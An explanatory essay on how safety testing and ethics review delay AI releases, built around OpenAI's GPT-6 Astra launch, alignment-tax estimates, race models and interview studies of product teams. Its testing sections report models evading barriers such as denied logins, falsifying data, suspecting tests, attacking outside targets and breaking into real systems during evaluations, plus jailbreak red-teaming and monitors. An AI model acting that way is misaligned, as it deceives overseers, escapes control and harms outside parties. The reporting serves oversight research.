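# Safety Testing and Ethics Review as a Cost of Delay in AI Product Development

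## Safety testing and ethics review before an AI release

A company that builds a large AI model checks it before selling it. Safety testing measures whether the model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into well-defended computers, or does them without being asked. Ethics review, usually done by a team outside the product group, checks a planned product for unfairness, privacy harm, misuse or harm to its users. Safety testing can continue after a release, but most of the pressure on both comes earlier, when the company has a date in mind and can't release a finished model until the checks are done.

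Alignment training is meant to make a model follow its developers' and users' intentions and avoid harm. It is separate from testing, which assesses the model without changing it.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The release is a good case to follow because the company published so much about the steps leading up to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards (some companies say "model card"). It is OpenAI's account of its own work, though it includes findings from outside testers, some of them unflattering.

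### Who does which work

The researchers who train a model also handle its alignment training, which continues throughout the training process. For Astra, OpenAI changed the mix of data in the first stage and the grading in the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The trainers also used an automated attacker to teach the model to resist manipulation. Most of this work is over by the time testers receive a nearly finished product, so faults that only retraining can fix are among the slowest to repair.

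A company's own evaluation teams and outside specialists carry out safety testing. They decide what to look for using a safety framework, the company's written rules on which test results require which safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that the company tracks, which are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold for any of these needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

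Ethics review is less visible to the public than safety testing. The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A chatbot that serves one group of users worse than another, or that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it, is very unlikely to cause harm on that scale, so the framework would not hold it back. OpenAI deals with such matters elsewhere. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two advisory groups, one of physicians and one of experts on well-being, that help guide OpenAI's work on mental health. These groups are the nearest thing to ethics review in the paper. The Astra card also reports test scores for emotional reliance and for conversations with users under 18, which an ethics reviewer would want to see.

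For each new product, the company must decide whether to offer it and to whom, which test scores alone cannot determine. In late September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The model's test results partly apply to such an agent, but the agent's effects on privacy and on users need a new review.

### From training to release

A release gate is a point in the schedule that a product cannot pass until a named person or body approves. OpenAI used a similar gate internally, requiring Astra models to pass a set of alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before employees could use them as coding agents.

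The main internal tests are automated tests and slower investigations by human experts. Each automated test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates a model may have crossed a threshold. One test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI set the mark at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 56%. Human experts then investigate what the automated scores suggest. For Astra, security specialists had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. More staff would not have shortened those runs by much.

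Testers also need more than one version of the model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse many test questions, which makes it look less capable than it is. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark, but it scored 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. OpenAI therefore runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version, which has had extra training to answer any request, however harmful.

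Other tests measure how the model behaves when nobody has told it to do harm. OpenAI built several of them after Astra's training ended, so that the training could not have prepared the model for them. In one, the model runs into a barrier, such as a denied login, while doing office work. Astra tried to get round the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models 54,218 coding tasks drawn from its employees' past work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

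Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Much of it involves looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. OpenAI tested Astra with old jailbreaks and variations on them, and used an automated search to look for new ones. The search found some, and the company added countermeasures. Four private firms also attacked the model. They could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

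According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way. OpenAI expects that some broadly effective jailbreaks will exist for any model of this type, and aims only to make them hard to find. Red teaming therefore has no natural end, and stops either when someone judges that an attacker would have to work hard enough or when the launch date arrives.

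Outside testers work on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI's testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. It offers them payment that does not depend on their findings. Some run their own tests, some review the company's methods, and some are subject experts who try the model on problems from their field.

Safety testing depends heavily on the evaluation window, the days testers have with a model before its release date. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, had three days with a near-final Astra, only two of them with fast access and a view of the model's reasoning. In one simulated research task, it found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way, because of the "limited evaluation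 window" and because Astra's written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 41% of samples at one high setting. Since 10,000 runs fitted into the window, computing time was evidently not the constraint, but working out what the runs meant takes longer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, could not complete one group of its tests on Astra and also named limited time as a constraint.

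Outside testers are useful partly because their results can differ from the developer's. OpenAI planted decoy targets around some very hard hacking exercises, and Astra attacked none of the decoys. UK AISI built its own simulation, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior was due to Astra guessing that the targets were fake.

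While the tests run, engineers build safeguards for the model's release. Astra's include programs that screen for dangerous requests and block the answers, a monitor that can halt an agent when it appears to exceed its instructions, and fuller access to the model's hacking skills for vetted security professionals. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned customers that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

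The results then inform the main decision on whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

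Developers normally publish the system card with the model. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for a major release. OpenAI (2026) also explains how its practices fit newer disclosure rules in California and the European Union. Cards can change after publication. On September 22, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had run with a faulty configuration.

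A developer can release a model in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get access first, with paying users to follow over the next days. OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request, and planned to continue testing during that preview. Monitoring of live use and outside research both continue after a full launch. UK AISI, for example, published a report on its Astra simulations on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

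### Harm from the tests themselves

Events in the summer of 2026 showed that an AI model can harm people before its public release. OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 28, UK AISI ran a security exercise 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes how a model still in development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its setup.

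The UK case shows that this is hard to avoid, because the conditions that make a test of models' full capabilities informative also make it dangerous. UK AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had allowed internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards, as testers commonly did.

Safeguards have to be in place before testing starts, so a release schedule needs time to build a secure test environment as well as time to run the tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for the company's research computers and automated monitoring of its most capable models during training and tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*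 (2026) also promises recommended security controls for outside testers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back parts of Astra's training and release while it put such measures in place.

### The steps that wait for the final model

A developer can do much of this work early. What remains depends on a model that is finished or nearly so.

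| Work | Can start early | Waits for the final or near-final model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Writing the tests, trial runs on earlier versions | The scores that count for the decision |
| Red teaming | Building automated attackers, collecting old jailbreaks | Attacks on the model together with its safeguards |
| Outside testing | Contracts, secure access, test design | The evaluation window |
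| Safeguards | Design, rules for vetted users | Tuning the detectors to the model |
| Ethics review | Most questions about the product's purpose, users and data | Checks of how the finished product treats people |
| System card and approval | Drafting, threat analysis | Final results and the decision itself |

The work in the right-hand column cannot be done earlier. For example, some of the detectors used with Astra read patterns in the model's internal activity. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the detectors again for each one. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, less time is left for this work. Testers can recover some of that time by working on a near-final version, as Apollo did, but the released version may behave differently. Astra's schedule was tight at the end, and OpenAI was still carrying out a new round of red teaming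 on September 1, two days before the launch.

Longer testing would nearly always reveal something more. OpenAI's framework treats any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the person who approves a release never has complete results. When the model is finished and the release date is close, that person still has open questions and has to decide whether to test longer or ship now.

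## The price of safety work and the price of delay

Testing a finished model for three more weeks costs a company wages, computing power and three weeks of sales. For a developer with a popular product, the lost sales are probably by far the largest of these costs. They are also the hardest to estimate, because they depend on what customers and rivals do in the meantime.

Companies publish little about any of these costs. The best recent figures concern Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had to tell investors about its finances and risks in 2026 before selling shares to the public.

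### Staff, testers and computing power

The research group Epoch AI put Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, made up of $2.9 billion for staff, $4.1 billion for computing power for research and training, and $2.7 billion for running the models for customers. How much of this went to safety is unknown. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its safety efforts were "resource-intensive" and had to share limited funds with computing power and expensive researchers, but did not say how much it spent on them.

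Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives a partial measure of the price of safety work by showing how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power used for AI research went to safety work, as The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reported. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. It also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the share had been 6% throughout 2025, it would have come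 to about $250 million.

Human testing can be relatively cheap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new set of filters. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Even at $200 an hour, that work would cost less than $1 million. Calendar time is harder to obtain, and when a company compresses the schedule, its testers bear some of the strain, as GPT-4o's evaluators did in 2024.

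### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded it less than a year later, when it had about 25 members.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that share. The half-dozen sources were anonymous but agreed on this. The team got a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

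The promise was loosely worded. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before disbanding it in May 2024 and still have been on schedule up to that point under the last reading. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total whenever the company bought more chips.

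A chip that a safety team is using can't train the next product. OpenAI reassessed its allocations every quarter, so its managers had to decide each time whether to give up that capacity. A pledge with a yearly schedule and a fixed method of calculation would have been harder to put off.

### The alignment tax

People who study these costs often call them the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one. This includes developers' time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to release the unaligned version. In the worst case, aligning a system would eliminate all of its performance.

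Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* sorts what a company gives up to align a model into three kinds of tax. A performance tax means the aligned model is worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, including researchers, chips and paid human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a trained model to one aligned well enough to release. Leike suggests measuring lost performance in computing power. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%.

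Some of the earliest detailed figures come from OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI already had GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own attempts. They then trained GPT-3 to give the kind of answer that the contractors had ranked highly.

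Training on the written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final stage took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.) But Leike's rough guess for the total cost of developing InstructGPT is 5–20% of GPT-3's, since it also includes building the software, managing the contractors and paying the researchers. A figure for computing power alone can therefore leave out most of the tax, which is a reason for caution about Anthropic's 6%.

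The work took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse much of its data and code to produce a fairly good model in three months. He did not expect the same speedup for much more capable models, because people would struggle to judge the models' answers and developers would need new methods.

InstructGPT's training also made it worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the final stage.

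Safeguards differ from other safety expenses because a company pays for them every time someone uses the model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read a user's request and Claude's answer, and stop the exchange if either appears to involve forbidden content, such as help with making a chemical weapon. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these filters, compared with 14% without them.

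This protection required 23.7% more computing power. It also raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. An earlier, much stricter prototype had refused far more, so the designers had already given up some protection to make the product usable. A 23.7% increase in everything Anthropic spent on running its models in 2025 would have cost about $640 million.

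The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses far less compute. The team first tried a filter that reads both sides of a conversation together. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute than the old filters, and anyone judging the method at that point would have concluded that better protection requires more compute. The team then added a lightweight first check, which reads patterns in internal activity that the model has to compute anyway. Only suspicious conversations go on to a more compute-intensive second check. This cut the filter's compute use by a factor of more than 40.

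Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers require roughly 1% more computing power and wrongly refuse 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000. One percent of the 2025 spending figure would be $27 million. The protection also improved. Attackers had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation but found none against its successor in 1,700 hours.

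Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less than either, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways. By his 10% standard, the 2025 classifiers added too much overhead for general use, but the 2026 version does not. Most of that difference came from a year of engineering, so a company that rejects a safeguard because of its overhead should probably reconsider after someone has tried to reduce it.

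### What safety spending brings back

The best-measured benefit of safety work is a more usable product. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the gain was equivalent to using more than 130 times as much computing power in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a text, the InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

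This is good evidence that alignment training can pay for itself, but weaker evidence that safety testing or ethics review can. The training helped because customers wanted a model that followed instructions, and InstructGPT followed harmful ones too. When users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A red team that finds a way to extract weapons advice from a model does useful work, but few paying customers would notice.

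A developer might also earn the trust of business customers. Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but according to Wang and Soni, it also said that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic's revenue had risen 1,300% in a year and that two business clients supplied about a fifth of it. Anthropic therefore has a lot to lose if either client stops trusting it. The growth shows little about trust, because Anthropic's models also became much more capable over the same period.

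There is some evidence that customers care more about capability than safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026 and attributes this largely to its models slipping in quality relative to its rivals' models. That is one observer's reading, and other things changed in the same months, but Anthropic's reputation for safety evidently did not prevent the slowdown.

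Avoided incidents may be worth the most, but they cannot be observed. Companies have disclosed how an incident can cost them, though. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning that dangerous abilities found after a launch could force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Anthropic might also face lawsuits over harm from its models and might not have enough insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

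Skipping a precaution can lose a company more time than it saves, because incidents also cause delays. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after incidents of its own, and briefly paused internal ones, while it secured the test environments. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face.

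### What a day of delay costs

Delay cost is what a company loses by releasing later, including customers lost to rivals. Total revenue is an upper limit on what is at stake. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the third quarter it took in $16.8 billion, or more than $180 million a day.

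Holding back one new model costs much less than that, because the older models are still on sale. The company loses only the extra money the new model would have brought in, minus the cost of running it. Some of those sales are delayed rather than lost.

How much revenue a delay loses depends mainly on competitors. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a continuous series of overlapping releases. If a model would be the best available for ten weeks before a competitor overtakes it on a fixed launch date, three more weeks of testing would remove nearly a third of the time it has to attract customers by being the best. If the competitor is also late, the same delay loses much less revenue.

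### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A company has a finished model that will earn $10 million a day on top of what its older models earn, and each day of delay loses that money for good. Three more weeks of testing, including time to fix what the testers find, would cost $5 million directly. The work would reduce the chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. An incident would cost the company $2 billion and other people $20 billion.

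Economists call harm that falls on others an externality; a plainer name is outside harm. The company's own calculation leaves it out.

| Effect of waiting three weeks | Company alone | Everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost (21 days × $10 million) | −$210 million | −$210 million |
| Direct cost of testing | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Expected harm avoided (2% of the cost of an incident) | +$40 million | +$440 million |
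| Net result | −$175 million | +$225 million |

Waiting would cost the company $215 million and gain it only $40 million, so it ships. When harm to everyone is counted, the benefit of waiting rises to $440 million, which exceeds the $215 million cost, so the company should have waited.

Even if the extra testing removed the whole 3% risk, it would save the company an expected $60 million, far less than it would cost. The company would agree to the same work only if it took no more than three and a half days, or if an incident would cost the company at least $10.75 billion. Courts could raise the company's cost from an incident towards that figure by making it pay for some of the outside harm.

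The result for everyone is much less certain because it leaves out what users lose while they wait. People who would have used the model to write software or look for a new drug go without it for three weeks, and the benefit they miss is worth more than the price they would have paid. Waiting would be no better than shipping if those losses reached $225 million, and worse if they exceeded it. Over 21 days, that is about $10.7 million a day, only slightly more than the company would earn. Users of a popular product could easily benefit by that much.

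The table also overstates the loss from delay when customers buy from a rival in the meantime. It counts the company's lost earnings as a loss to everyone, but much of that money goes to the rival. The customers also lose less, because they have something nearly as good to use. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when close substitutes exist, which is also when a company has most reason to fear losing customers.

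The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. If testing reduced the risk only from 3% to 2.1%, the harm avoided would be worth $198 million, and waiting would not be worthwhile even with everyone counted. Companies won't learn the true probabilities quickly from experience. A company that released ten models, each with a 3% chance of a serious incident, would still have about a three in four chance of seeing none. Its managers might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that their testing had been sufficient.

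### When companies race

So far the cost of delay has been a fixed number, but part of it depends on whether rivals also wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers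 losing as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces ε more risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. No team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), where the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n). If μ/(e × n) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

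More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely. A higher μ makes it less likely, because teams then differ more in skill and gain less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
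| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when taking a risk would improve their chances of winning. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When everyone's progress is public, the leader cuts safety unless it has a comfortable lead. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the two-team risks of 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%.

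The results have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win. If skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Every team in this model would suffer from a disaster, yet they still cut safety. In the worked example, by contrast, the company ships because most of the harm falls on other people. Making companies pay for that harm would help, but Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests that a close race could still push safety below the level the companies would prefer.

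The percentages shouldn't be applied to actual AI companies, and the directions of the effects are more credible than their sizes. The model assumes one race, one prize and one possible disaster, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few weeks or months, and the company in second place still has plenty of customers.

The finding about knowledge complicates Anthropic's proposal that AI companies regularly publish figures on their development. Some of these figures, such as the share of research done by AI, could show rivals how fast Anthropic is moving. In the model, that kind of knowledge usually adds to the danger. Figures on safety spending or the oversight of AI agents could instead help rivals judge whether Anthropic is being careful.

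### When companies cooperate on safety

That second kind of information matters a great deal in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The paper treats careful development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if they all kept up their safety work, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. A company cooperates here by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and it can still compete on everything else.

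They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company expects the others to cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- Low exposure: a company that is careful while others are not loses little.
- Low advantage: a company that cuts safety while others are careful gains little.
- Shared downside: all of them lose a lot if nobody is careful.

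The worked example shows why trust may not be enough. Suppose that $180 million of the company's $210 million delay cost is business that would move to a rival in the same position. If both companies wait, neither loses that business to the other. Each pays $35 million for the delay and the testing and avoids $40 million in expected harm, so both are $5 million better off than if both had shipped. But if one company is certain that the other will wait, it can ship at once and take the $180 million in business. High trust therefore makes shipping more tempting, and the companies still need something that reduces the advantage of shipping while the other waits.

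Askell and colleagues point out that companies that compete repeatedly have a reason to cooperate early, because a company that stops cooperating can expect the others to retaliate in the next round. Customers, courts and regulators can also make cutting safety less profitable. Askell and colleagues think these outside pressures are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also want to launch quickly, have not pushed each other to lower safety standards.

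AI companies meet some of the five conditions better than others. The shared downside is large. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The companies are much further from meeting the low exposure condition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down in a September 2026 essay, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow down on its own.

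All of this assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it might not be, and say they are analyzing more pessimistic scenarios. A company that enters later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and know more about the rules it will face. If the first-mover advantage is weak, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to race to the bottom on safety.

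The evidence on AI models is mixed. Because customers can switch easily, as Leike points out, a late company loses them quickly but can also win them back quickly with a better model. Anthropic's slow third quarter may turn out to be an example, since thezvi expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth. If lost customers return, the true cost of a delay is smaller than the sales missed during it. The company in the worked example would choose to wait, even without a law or agreement, if the true cost of its three-week delay were less than $35 million, or about $1.7 million a day.

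## Why product teams see review as an obstacle

The people who build AI products seldom need to calculate the cost of delay to feel that a review takes too long. They have a launch date, and their careers depend partly on meeting it. Three interview studies describe this daily pressure, mostly in ethics review rather than safety testing of the largest models.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so some of those who knew most may be missing. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Both studies mainly give the ethics staff's view of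 product teams. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on interviews with 25 product managers, who set a team's priorities and are responsible for releasing its product, and a survey of 303 people in product management jobs.

### A fixed date and a late review

Product teams were seldom openly hostile to ethics staff. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that teams liked her suggestions but said they had no time to act on them before the launch. Senior managers set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers had to fit in all the work that came before launch.

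Product teams also plan for the short term. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams' goals typically covered two weeks to three months, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. A project that needs six months to show a result doesn't fit into one quarter's goals, so the team can put it off every quarter without deciding against it. One participant said that in the vast majority of cases, product teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end.

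By then it is often too late for the better repairs. If a model treats some users badly because of its training data, the thorough solution is to collect new data and retrain the model, which nobody will do a week before launch. The same participant now put little effort into recommending such work and concentrated on repairs a team could still make at the end. Another guessed that product teams would choose a superficial fix nine times out of ten when the ethics staff were not involved. At one company, somebody added a company-wide list of blocked terms before some public demonstrations, and the list broke other systems.

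Ethics staff can't always start earlier, even when they want to. Some product teams kept their release dates secret. Others gave the reviewers no proper way to test the product, and one reviewer had to write programs to scrape its output in order to audit it.

The cost of a review depends almost entirely on when it starts. A two-week fairness check that begins ten weeks before launch runs alongside other work and delays nothing. If it begins one week before launch, it delays the product by a week, which would cost the company in the earlier example $70 million. The reviewers' wages are the same either way. The late start caused the loss, but everyone in the company sees a finished product waiting for a reviewer.

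An ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that early contact would prevent most of the anger at late suggestions, and others reported good experiences when they joined a project at the design stage. Early involvement can't help with tests that need the finished model, so the schedule has to include time for those from the beginning.

### Results that earn nobody a promotion

Technology companies often set priorities using a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by how much they improve them. Ethics work rarely adds anything that a manager can count. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on user engagement. The burden of proof was entirely on his team, which had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw such proof while he was there, so the company continued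 to favour engagement.

Product teams also complain, reasonably, that they can't schedule work that has no agreed end. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them.

In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about 77% of respondents said that they or their team struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsible use of generative AI meant, and 37% named a lack of incentives. This suggests that vagueness is the more common problem, but the two can combine. One product manager interviewed wanted a promotion but couldn't get it without shipping, and said it was "a disaster for the company" when a launch was blocked with no explanation of how to proceed.

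Respondents more often took the precautions that caused less delay. Some 47% had taken steps to protect private data, which one manager can do without slowing anything down, but only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had done red teaming. The odds that a respondent had done red teaming were 14.4 times as high where the employer had a policy on generative AI. That is a large difference, but the gap in probability is smaller than the gap in odds. If the chance were 5% without a policy, it would be about 43% with one, or less than nine times as high.

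The survey also doesn't show that writing a policy causes red teaming, since a company that takes the subject seriously may do both. The respondents reported on themselves, and only a fifth worked in information technology. Google funded the research.

Ethics staff and engineers tend to think product managers decide whether an ethical problem delays a launch. The product managers mostly disagreed. They thought they were applying standards that senior managers had set, and some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked. An engineer can therefore raise a concern with a product manager, who passes it to an executive, without anyone deciding what to do about it. The product then launches on the planned date, because the launch is already scheduled and needs no further decision.

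### How the reviewer becomes the delay

Reviewers ask for more time near the end of a project, when the product works and the launch date is close. They usually have little authority. An applied scientist who joined a major launch told Ahlawat and colleagues that the job had been described as three months of work before shipping, in which "it doesn't matter what you find". The company had well-developed guidelines on AI ethics.

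At the eight companies, ethics staff had far more say over measuring problems than over fixing them. Unlike measuring a problem, fixing it can disrupt the product team's plans by removing a feature they want to sell.

Objecting is also personally risky. One person in the study by Ali and colleagues had started a company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected to find a serious fault around the time of a launch, and he would have had no protection when he reported it. Interviewees said that colleagues from marginalised groups often felt this pressure more. Because reviewers had little formal power, they relied on friendly contacts in other teams, and frequent reorganisations disrupted those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. Companies sometimes disband the whole team. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen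 people.

Reviewers adapt by describing their work differently. Some avoid the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offer to help make a better product. Others enlist lawyers. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer saying a regulation requires something overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A product manager who worked on fairness said there is "virtually no way" to start work that clearly hurts the product's results unless there is a legal risk. The study's title refers to the ethics work that remains, which is narrow enough to count as legal compliance, quality control or the handling of a scandal.

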